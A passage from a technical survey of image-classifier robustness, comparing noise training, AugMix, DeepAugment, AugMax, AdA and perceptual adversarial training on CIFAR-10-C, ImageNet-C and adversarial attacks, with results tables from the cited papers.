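The last row averages the published results for the twelve corruptions other than noise. When every training image had noise added, the whole gain came from noisy test images, and accuracy on the other corruptions fell slightly. When half the images had noise added, accuracy also improved on most of the other corruptions. Training with noise on half the images matched small-radius adversarial training on these twelve corruptions, so its lead over that method on the full benchmark comes entirely from noise, the kind of corruption it trained on.

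To find out why the clean half matters, Kireev and colleagues measured each network's loss on 1,000 test images as they raised σ from 0 to 0.1. The network trained with noise on every image had its lowest loss just below σ = 0.05, the training level, and higher loss under both weaker and stronger noise. They call this σ-overfitting because the network has adapted to the amount of noise as well as to its type.

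On CIFAR-10, almost every copy of an image with noise of σ = 0.05 lies at a distance of 2.7 to 2.9 from the original. The noisy training images form a thin shell around each original, and the training objective does not control the loss between the original and the shell. Adversarial training controls it because a low worst-case loss in a ball means a low loss everywhere in the ball. Kireev and colleagues found no σ-overfitting in their adversarially trained networks.

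On ImageNet-100 the effect was larger. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% for an ordinary network, 55.2% for one trained with noise on half of its images, and 46.7% for one trained with noise on every image. The last figure is for σ = 0.001, the smallest value in the search and about a quarter of one brightness level in an image file. Every larger value tested gave lower accuracy.

Keeping half of the images clean reduces σ-overfitting but does not remove it. The network is trained on clean images and very noisy ones but nothing in between, and on ImageNet-100 its loss peaked at σ = 0.2, at about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45. Its clean accuracy also fell by almost three points. Rusak and colleagues found a drop of only 0.2 points with the same mixture, perhaps because they started from a trained network.

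### Learning the most harmful noise

If Gaussian noise helps this much, noise designed to confuse the classifier might help more. Rusak and colleagues tested this with Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), in which a second, very small network learns what noise to add. The training problem is

minimise over θ: maximum over φ of E over (x, y) and δ of [ L(θ, clip(x + δ), y) ]

where θ contains the classifier's weights, φ contains the noise generator's weights, δ is noise from the generator, and "clip" cuts pixel values back to between 0 and 1. The procedure is as follows.

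1. Feed the generator an array of normal random numbers, one for each pixel value. It turns them into noise through four convolutional layers. In the 1×1 version, each layer looks at one pixel at a time, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours. In the 3×3 version, one layer looks at blocks of 3×3 pixels, so the noise can form small clumps. At the start of training, the generator produces Gaussian noise.
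2. Rescale the noise so that the change to the image has a fixed ℓ2 length after clipping. Otherwise the generator could raise the loss simply by making the noise stronger. The length is 135 for the 1×1 version, which is the average for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping, and 70 for the 3×3 version.
3. Alternate between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it.
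4. In each of the classifier's batches, leave 50% of the images clean, add noise from the current generator to 30%, and add noise from saved earlier generators to 20%. This replay keeps the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle.
5. Every third of an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images), replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier. Rusak and colleagues found this crucial, because a generator can get stuck on one kind of noise.

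PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas ANT's generator does not take the image as input and can only learn a noise distribution that is harmful on average. ANT therefore prepares the classifier for the average sample from the worst noise distribution, which is a much weaker requirement than resisting the worst perturbation for each image.

Learned noise is still considerably more harmful than Gaussian noise. For the median image, an ordinary ResNet-50 made a mistake once Gaussian noise reached an ℓ2 length of 39, or learned noise a length of about 16. After 1×1 training, these lengths were 137 for Gaussian noise and 95 for learned noise.

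### What the learned noise adds on ImageNet-C

| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | Without the three noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT, 1×1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT, 1×1, without replay | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
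| ANT, 3×3, and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Most of ANT's gain comes simply from adding noise. Outside the three noise corruptions, the 3×3 version is no better than well-tuned Gaussian noise, and the 1×1 version is only 0.6 points better. Clumped noise helps most clearly on snow, where accuracy was 39%, compared with 35% for Gaussian noise. AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of each image, does better than either version on the non-noise corruptions.

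Rusak and colleagues argue that the 3×3 noise differs enough from the benchmark's noises for the full ImageNet-C score to be fair. Kireev and colleagues partly disagree, because the generator has a direct connection from input to output that lets some of the original Gaussian noise through. It is therefore safer to compare the figures that exclude the noise corruptions.

The best result came from combining noise with stylised images, which are training images repainted in the style of random artworks. Here too, Gaussian noise did about as well as learned noise. Averaging the published results for each corruption gives an accuracy of about 52% on the full benchmark and 50.5% when the noise corruptions are excluded. The combination also raised accuracy on fog from 46% to 57% and on contrast from 39% to 53%, so training on noise doesn't have to reduce accuracy on these corruptions if the training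 images also vary in other ways.

### Attacks on noise-trained networks

Rusak and colleagues attacked these networks mainly to check that noise training had not made them easier to fool. They used two gradient-based attacks with 200 steps, PGD for ℓ∞ and DDN for ℓ2.

| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
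| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| ANT, 1×1 | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Both kinds of noise training helped by nearly the same amount, but the radii tested are very small. The usual ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet, 4/255, is about 16 times as large as the one here, and the usual ℓ2 radius of 3 is 25 times as large. A network that already misclassifies 71% of images at ε = 0.001 will probably classify almost none correctly at 4/255.

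The gain under attack is also much smaller than the gain under noise would suggest. If the boundaries were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be the median noise length divided by √n (388), or about 0.10 for the ordinary network and 0.35 for the ANT network. The ANT network should then get well over half of the images right under an ℓ2 attack of 0.12. It got 50.1%, so about half of the images had an error within 0.12. Noise training evidently moved errors much farther away in random directions than in the worst ones.

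On MNIST, the gains under attack were larger. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, smaller than the usual 0.3, Gaussian training raised accuracy from 55.8% to 73.6%, and ANT raised it to 76.3%. On corrupted digits, both methods reached 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary network and 75.6% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

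Gaussian augmentation minimises the average loss over random perturbations, and adversarial training minimises the largest loss. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale between these two. For perturbations δ drawn from a chosen distribution, they measure the loss by its q-norm:

‖L‖_q = ( E over δ of [ L(x + δ)^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. (The q here is unrelated to the p of an ℓp ball.)

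Suppose that the loss is 0.1 on 99 of every 100 random perturbations and 5 on the remaining one.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 0.149 |
| q = 2 | 0.51 |
| q = 10 | 3.2 |
| q = 100 | 4.8 |
| Maximum | 5 |

The bad perturbation barely affects the average, while the maximum would be the same even if that perturbation were one in a billion. An intermediate q reflects both how bad the errors are and how common they are. It also makes sense for Gaussian noise, which has no true worst case because it can in principle be of any length.

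The q-norm is hard to compute. The bad perturbation accounts for nearly all of its value at q = 10, but 50 random draws would miss that perturbation 60% of the time and give an estimate of 0.1. Rice and colleagues therefore raise an exponent t gradually from 0 to q, and at each stage draw perturbations with probability proportional to L^t times their original probability. The geometric mean of the losses they collect estimates the q-norm. In the example, they would draw the bad perturbation 1% of the time at t = 0, 34% at t = 1 and 96% at t = 2.

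For neural networks, Rice and colleagues make these draws by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The gradient of the loss pushes the perturbation towards higher losses, while random changes to its momentum keep it moving. At the edge of an ℓ∞ ball, it bounces back. Every draw takes several gradient steps, so the method suits measurement better than training. They also say its settings need careful tuning.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace q with a setting that is easier to interpret. They choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and count an image as correct if the classifier errs on at most that share of random perturbations. For training, they need a loss that gradients can reduce, so they use the average of the worst ρ share of losses, a measure that comes from finance. In the example with ρ = 5%, this average is 1.08. Each training step has three parts:

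1. Draw several random perturbations of each image and compute the losses.
2. Adjust a threshold for each image until about a share ρ of its losses lie above it.
3. Update the network to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed the threshold, and ignore the other draws.

Robey and colleagues also prove that resisting all but a fixed share of perturbations can sacrifice much less accuracy than resisting all of them. For a linear classifier of two normally distributed classes, the loss of accuracy shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows. The loss also vanishes in high dimensions for linear regression. In other problems they construct, resisting every perturbation takes many more training examples than resisting all but a fixed share.

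### Results at the standard radius

Robey and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, with perturbations drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. They then attacked the same networks with PGD at the same radius.

| Training | Clean | Random perturbations | Images with at least 99% of draws correct | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
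| q-norm | 85.1% | 84.4% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

As intended, probabilistically robust training had the highest accuracy under random perturbations, and it lost almost no clean accuracy. Under attack, it was no better than ordinary training. The q-norm network lost as much clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one and gained only two points under attack. Robey and colleagues chose q themselves, so another value might have done better. A related objective, which averages an exponential of the loss, reached 8.9%.

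Results on other datasets were similar but less extreme. On photographs of house numbers, the q-norm network kept 18.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.9% for adversarial training. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, probabilistically robust training kept 26.0%, compared with 94.5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still concludes that training on average-case perturbations does not make classifiers robust enough, and adds that the value of q has no clear relationship to the resulting robustness.

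A smaller ρ moves the objective towards the worst case, and Robey and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy. But random draws can miss errors that an attacker would find. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 can get 99% of these draws right with its boundary only about 0.04 from the image. If all its weights are of equal size, an ℓ∞ attacker with the same radius can push the image 1.74 towards the boundary, about 40 times as far. If the boundary were 0.87 away, the attacker could still cross it easily, but a random draw would do so with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. No feasible number of draws would find such an error, whereas an attacker can find it by following the gradient.

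## What is gained when training searches for the most harmful augmentation?

Adversarial Noise Training searches for the noise most harmful to a classifier, but most corruptions are not noise. In 2021, two groups applied the same idea to other kinds of change. AugMax searches for the most harmful blend of several edited copies of an image, and AdversarialAugment (AdA) searches for the most harmful distortion that an image-processing network can produce. Both build on methods that alter training images at random. Those methods already do so well on CIFAR-10-C that adding a search gains at most three points. AdA gains more on ImageNet-C. It also makes networks more robust to attack, but they remain far less robust than adversarially trained networks at the standard perturbation radii.

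### AugMix: random edits, blended

AugMix alters training images with ordinary editing operations, such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). A long chain of such operations can ruin a picture, so Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, blend several short chains with the original:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, and apply each to the original image x. This gives c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x).
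2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1 (from a Dirichlet distribution) and average the three results with them.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 (from a Beta distribution) and blend the average with the original:

x′ = m x + (1 − m) [ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x) ]

4. Repeat the procedure to get a second altered copy, x″.

With the default settings, half of the final image is on average the untouched original. The network then trains on the loss

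L(p(x), y) + λ JS( p(x), p(x′), p(x″) )

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three lists disagree. If M is their average,

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p(x), M) + KL(p(x′), M) + KL(p(x″), M) ]

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" 90% on the original and 60% and 30% on the copies. The divergence is then 0.14. It would be zero if all three agreed. The correct label appears only in the loss on the original image, so the network learns to treat the copies like the original without ever seeing a label for them.

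On CIFAR-10-C, training with AugMix reduced the error of a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random chains alone reduced it to 17.0%, blending them reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss brought it to 11.2%. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave 26.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, with gains on every corruption, including fog and contrast. Error on clean images also fell slightly. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, such as changes to brightness and contrast.

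### DeepAugment: random damage to an image network

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) use DeepAugment to get more varied distortions from neural networks that take an image and return an image. The two networks are EDSR, which enlarges low-resolution pictures, and CAE, which compresses pictures and reconstructs them. As an image passes through, DeepAugment randomly damages the network by changing some of its weights (for example, zeroing, negating or transposing them) or by altering the signals between layers. The picture comes out with strange colours and textures but still shows the same object. The classifier trains on the clean images together with a distorted set from each network.

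Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 53.6% on ImageNet-C, the best published result at the time for that architecture. The combination also had the lowest error of all the methods that Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues tested on 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr. On paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it reduced a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while a network adversarially trained at 4/255 had an error of 68.6%. But DeepAugment did not help a shop-front classifier trained on North American images to classify French ones. Its error on the French images was 56.7% without DeepAugment and 59.1% with it.

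### Why good average coverage does not stop attacks

In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with both AugMix and DeepAugment. The network labelled 92.0% of corrupted images correctly. Its accuracy was 2.9% under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

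Random augmentation, like training on random noise, gives little protection against harmful changes that it almost never produces. Most attacks are also outside the range of the augmentations, because no combination of rotations and posterised colours is likely to reproduce a perturbation computed from the classifier's gradient.

The same gap appears within a single type of corruption. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turn fog, snow, JPEG compression and elastic distortion into attacks. A program that draws snow, for example, has settings that determine the flakes. A benchmark chooses these settings at random, but if the picture changes smoothly with them, an attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's loss to find the worst ones. In these tests, random distortions barely affected classifiers, while optimised ones caused confident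 errors. The optimised snowflakes did more damage than the random ones despite being fainter, because of where they fell.

Training against ℓp attacks is a poor defence against optimised fog. It makes networks worse on random fog, and an attacker who can choose among the same fogs will do at least as much damage as random selection does. In tests by Calian and colleagues, ℓ2 training reduced the average error on JPEG-compressed images from 23% to 11%, but this doesn't show whether it protects against optimised compression, because a low average error does not limit the worst case.

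### AugMax: the worst blend of random edits

AugMax, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, keeps AugMix's random choice of operations, strengths and chain lengths. It changes only the blend. Instead of drawing m and the weights w at random, it looks for the values that make the classifier's loss as large as possible:

maximise over m and w: L( f( m x + (1 − m) [ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x) ] ), y )

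The weights must still add up to 1, and m must stay between 0 and 1. The search takes up to ten gradient steps on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The classifier then trains on the clean image and the worst blend, with a consistency loss that also includes an ordinary AugMix copy.

Once the three chains are fixed, AugMax searches over only three numbers, m and two of the weights, since the third weight follows from the others. A PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image can search over 3,072 numbers. The small search keeps AugMax fast, with an ImageNet epoch taking 5,264 seconds, compared with 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for ordinary adversarial training. But searching over so few numbers also gives little reason to expect resistance to attacks that change each pixel separately.

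AugMax also needs a change to the network. Batch normalisation layers rescale each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of images. These statistics differ between clean and AugMax images, and AugMax images also vary a great deal among themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore normalise half of the features at each such layer using each image's own statistics (instance normalisation). The other half still goes through batch normalisation, but with separate statistics for clean and AugMax images.

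| Corruption accuracy | Ordinary | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 74.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet | 73.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNeXt-29 | 71.7% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 30.9% | 34.6% | 35.0% |

CIFAR-100-C is the same kind of test with 100 classes. Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from AugMix, and some of the rest comes from the new normalisation. The normalisation alone raised AugMix's accuracy on the Wide ResNet from 89.0% to 89.7%, and the search added another point. On ImageNet, AugMax gained 0.4 points on corrupted images and lost 0.4 on clean ones.

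Wang and colleagues also moved the search to other parts of the procedure, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix (everything random) | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax (random edits, worst blend) | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| Worst edit strengths, random blend | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Worst edit strengths, worst blend | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| AugMix and PGD attacks | 61.7% | 51.4% |
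| PGD attacks only | 60.9% | 47.7% |

When the search controlled the strength of the edits as well as the blend, the results got much worse, and the network did ten points worse on corrupted images than one with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues think useful training images have to be varied as well as hard. When they plotted a network's internal features, images from a PGD attack clustered near the borders between classes, whereas AugMax images were hard but spread out.

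The test of worst-case robustness uses rotations and shifts. For each image, the attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the most harmful. Accuracy was 30.3% with ordinary training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. The gain is real, but the attack is modest and its changes are much like those in training, since AugMix's operations include rotations and shifts.

### AdA: the worst change to an image network's weights

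AdA gives the search far more freedom. Like DeepAugment, it distorts pictures by altering the weights of an image-to-image network, but it chooses the alterations to fool the classifier. Let c be that network, φ its trained weights and δ the change to them. Calian and colleagues train the classifier's weights θ to

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L( f_θ( c_{φ+δ}(x) ), y ) ]

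The form is the same as in adversarial training, but the attacker changes the network's weights instead of the pixels. The limit on δ applies to each layer i separately:

‖δᵢ‖₂ / ‖φᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν for every layer i

The radius ν is therefore relative to the ℓ2 length of a layer's weights. At the usual setting of 0.015, weights with a length of 20 may change by at most 0.3. For each training image, AdA works as follows.

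1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Pass the image through the altered network, classify the result, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image network's weights.
3. Take a step that raises the loss, then shrink the change in any layer that exceeds the limit. Repeat ten times on CIFAR-10 or three times on ImageNet.
4. Compare the distorted picture with the original. If they differ too much, blend the original back in.
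5. Train the classifier on the result, with the original label.

Step 4 protects the image's content, because even small changes to the weights occasionally ruin a picture. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. If the altered image differs from the original by more than a set limit, AdA looks for the most distorted blend of the two that stays within the limit. To save time, it measures SSIM for nine blends and fits a curve through the results, so the limit holds only approximately.

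The search is computationally demanding. EDSR has about 1.4 million weights, and every training image needs its own set of changes to them. Calian and colleagues had to process CIFAR-10 images eight at a time on each chip, and they trained on ImageNet crops of only 128 × 128 pixels.

### The corruption-coverage assumption

Calian and colleagues prove that an idealised AdA is consistent, which means that its error on unknown corruptions goes to zero as the training data grow. The proof covers two-class problems in which some classifier of the chosen type makes no mistakes. Let α be the unknown distribution of corruptions in the world, and β a distribution over the corruptions that the image network can produce. The proof assumes that:

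- any set of corruptions with a positive probability under α also has a positive probability under β; and
- the corruptions from β never change the correct label.

If the classifier makes no mistakes on the worst corruption β can produce, it also makes none on the corruptions from α, because β covers them.

An idealised DeepAugment, which samples from β at random, is consistent under the same assumption, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a search. The two methods differ when data is limited. Suppose some kind of haze makes up 20% of real corruptions but only 0.1% of those sampled from β. A classifier that fails on all of it has an average training error of just 0.1%, but an error of 20% in use. A search for the worst case would find the haze.

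Real corruptions probably do not satisfy the assumption exactly, so Calian and colleagues also prove a weaker result. The final error is at most the share of images too close to a class boundary plus the share of real corruptions that β misses. Neither result covers pixel attacks, because the image network may be unable to produce an attacker's perturbation.

Calian and colleagues tested coverage by searching for weight changes that would turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their corrupted versions. EDSR imitated most of the 15 corruptions well, with an average similarity of 0.91, and CAE reached 0.84. Both did badly on brightness and snow. Because the search discouraged large weight changes without enforcing the limit ν, the results show that the networks can imitate many corruptions, but not whether they can do so with the small changes AdA allows in training.

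### AdA's results on CIFAR-10

Calian and colleagues report an average error (their mCE on this dataset) of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C for AdA combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, or 92.2% accuracy. They compare it with 10.90% for AugMix and 8.11% for DeepAugment. In a closer comparison, they trained the same network with AugMix and DeepAugment but without AdA, and its error was 7.99%, only 0.16 points higher. Changing AdA's radius ν within a modest range moved the error between 7.83% and 8.41%, so a difference this small is not good evidence of any gain from the search.

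The results are different under attack. The AdA rows below use EDSR as the image network, and the adversarially trained networks used the standard radii of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| AugMix | 96.1% | 87.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 7.2% |
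| AugMix, DeepAugment | 95.4% | 92.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 23.2% |
| AdA | 93.4% | 84.5% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 72.4% | 41.1% |
| AdA, DeepAugment | 91.2% | 87.6% | 26.3% | 2.9% | 76.6% | 56.3% |
| AdA, AugMix, DeepAugment | 94.9% | 92.2% | 18.6% | 1.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.1% | 76.4% | 51.7% | 16.6% | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 91.0% | 82.6% | 67.1% | 30.7% | 86.0% | 79.8% |

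Adding AdA to the other two methods raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack at 0.5 from 2.9% to 18.6%, although AdA never perturbs pixels directly. Calian and colleagues suggest that small changes to the first layers of the image network act much like small changes to the pixels. ℓ2 adversarial training was still more than three times as accurate at this radius. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the gap is small at 1/255 but grows quickly. The AdA network's accuracy fell to 13.9% at 4/255 and must be lower at the standard 8/255.

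AdA also avoids the increase in error on fog and contrast that adversarial training causes. On its own, it reduced error on fog from 17% to 12% and on contrast from 29% to 15%, while ℓ2 adversarial training raised them to 34% and 45%. Whether training on worst cases damages performance on these corruptions therefore depends on which changes the search may make. AdA's images include colour shifts across the whole picture, which small pixel perturbations cannot produce. The ordinary network in these experiments was rather weak, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%, so part of AdA's gain over it may reflect better training overall.

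### A larger gain on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet, Calian and colleagues used AdA with four image networks, each applied to a quarter of the images in a batch. The other two were a network trained to fill in missing pixels and a second kind of autoencoder.

| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean | mCE | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 82.4% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
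| AugMix, DeepAugment | 71.6% | 70.1% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AdA (EDSR), DeepAugment | 73.6% | 65.6% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 1.2% |
| AdA (all four), AugMix, DeepAugment | 69.3% | 62.9% | 27.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Here, adding AdA to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered mCE by seven points. About 70% of the reduction in average error came from pixelated images, where error fell from 64% to 36%, and JPEG images, where it fell from 72% to 45%. Part of the JPEG gain reversed an earlier increase, because AugMix and DeepAugment together had raised that error from 56% to 72%. Error on fog images rose slightly, from 38% to 41%.

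Different training methods did best on corrupted images and under attack. Neither produced a model that is robust to attack by the usual standard. The ℓ2 radius tested here is one sixth of the usual one on ImageNet, and accuracy was close to zero at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which is half the usual one.

### Searching and staying close to the original

A further experiment by Calian and colleagues isolates the effect of the search. They trained networks with AdA on CIFAR-10, without the other augmentations, and varied the number of search steps:

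| Search steps | 0 (random start only) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on CIFAR-10-C | 28.4% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 15.5% |

Random weight changes within AdA's limit barely improved on ordinary training, which had an error of 29.4%. A few steps of search nearly halved the error. Yet AugMix and DeepAugment each reached about 12% without search, by making larger and more varied changes. On CIFAR-10-C, searching therefore mainly substitutes for variety, and adds little once the augmentations are varied enough.

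*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) examines what makes random augmentations effective, comparing AugMix, DeepAugment and three other methods on corruptions and adversarial attacks. Every method that sometimes produces images very close to the originals beat ordinary training in overall robustness. AugMix produces many such images and was among the best on CIFAR and on a small version of ImageNet. StyleAug, which changes the style of the whole picture, produces none and brought no gain. But stylised images lowered mCE from 80.6% to 73.3% in earlier experiments by Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, although that training also included the original photographs.

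Keeping augmented images close to the originals cannot be enough by itself, since AdA's random starting points are also close and barely helped. A good overall rank also means little at the standard radii. In tests by Calian and colleagues, AugMix used on its own kept 0.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5.

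## Can adversarial training be changed so that corruption accuracy also rises?

Plain adversarial training requires a choice between the two kinds of robustness. A small radius raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but probably gives little protection at 8/255, while a large radius lowers accuracy on clean, foggy and low-contrast images. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups changed more than the radius, altering how the attack is limited, how the network normalises attacked images, and which labels or image components it learns from. Most of these changes raise corruption accuracy above that of plain adversarial training, but few of the resulting networks have also shown good robust accuracy at the standard radii.

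### A distance closer to human perception

ℓ2 distance is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms recognition. In CIFAR-10-C, the strongest brightness change has an average ℓ2 length of 13.0, and the strongest impulse noise has one of only 8.2. Yet the ordinary network of Kireev and colleagues labels 93% of brightened images correctly and 51% of those with impulse noise.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), introduced in 2018, measures the distance between two images by comparing the activations they produce in a trained convolutional network.

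1. Pass both images through the network and record the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, the values of all the channels form a vector.
2. Rescale every vector to length 1.
3. In each layer, take the squared difference between the two images' vectors at each position, and average over the positions.
4. Add up the layers and take the square root.

With u for the rescaled vectors, this is

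d(x, x′) = √( sum over layers of [ mean over positions of ‖u(x) − u(x′)‖² ] )

If the vectors turn by 90 degrees at half the positions in one layer and nothing else changes, the squared difference is 2 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so the distance is 1. The original LPIPS also weights the activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike.

By LPIPS distance, the strongest impulse noise (0.45) is a much larger change than the strongest brightness shift (0.13). LPIPS also reflects the severity of elastic distortion better than ℓ2 does. As severity increases, the average ℓ2 length falls from 7.4 to 4.8, while the LPIPS distance dips slightly and then rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks an ordinary network's error rate across severities more closely than ℓ2 does for every group of corruptions except noise.

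### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a defence against every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they use LPIPS as a substitute. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) has the usual form, with a new limit on the attack:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ maximum over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

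The inner search is harder than ordinary PGD. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only means cutting off large pixel changes, but the set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no simple shape. One of the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues devised therefore replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

maximise over x̃: ( highest wrong score − correct score ) − λ × max( 0, d(x, x̃) − ε )

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The full attack tries several values of λ for each image. Training uses a faster version that raises λ on a fixed schedule.

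On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks against five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, optimised JPEG compression, small spatial distortions and recolouring. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 0.5% with ℓ∞ adversarial training, 12.3% with ℓ2 training and 32.5% with PAT, even though PAT used none of these attacks in training. PAT's accuracy against each single attack must be at least 32.5%, so it does defend against each of them at the perturbation limits used in that study.

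However, PAT's protection depends on the choice of metric. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS hardened against adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a PAT network resisted attacks fairly well under the original LPIPS limit but was highly vulnerable under the hardened one. The comparison may exaggerate this weakness, because the same numerical limit can allow a larger visible change in one metric than in another. It still shows that robustness under one learned metric does not guarantee robustness under another.

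PAT does less well on common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues tuned its radius for CIFAR-10-C and report an accuracy of 80.6% in their main comparison and 82.4% in a breakdown by severity, both below the 83.4% of ℓ2 training. On ImageNet-100, they tested a PAT network supplied by Laidlaw and colleagues, which reached 71.5% on clean images and 45.2% on corrupted ones. A smaller network with standard training reached 86.6% and 47.5%. PAT was clearly ahead only at the highest severity, with 29.1% against 25.4%. As with ℓp training at large radii, the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the greater resistance to corruption.

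### RLAT: perturbing activations instead of images

PAT is also slow, taking 9.4 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card, compared with 1.3 hours for ℓ2 training. Kireev and colleagues developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) to avoid the difficult search.

Suppose that a single layer defines the distance. Let φ(x) be the activations there and h the rest of the network, so that the whole network computes h(φ(x)). Leaving out the rescaling of the vectors, the perceptual attacker's problem is

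maximise over δ: L( h(φ(x + δ)), y ), with ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Write v for the change in the activations, φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The perturbation affects the answer only through v, so the attacker could choose v directly, provided that some image produces it. RLAT drops that last condition:

maximise over v: L( h(φ(x) + v), y ), with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε

The allowed set is now an ordinary ℓ2 ball, so enforcing the limit takes one rescaling. The attacker has more choices than before, including activations that no image could produce, so the exact worst case is at least as bad as in the original problem.

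In practice, RLAT perturbs the input and five places inside a ResNet-18. One training step works as follows.

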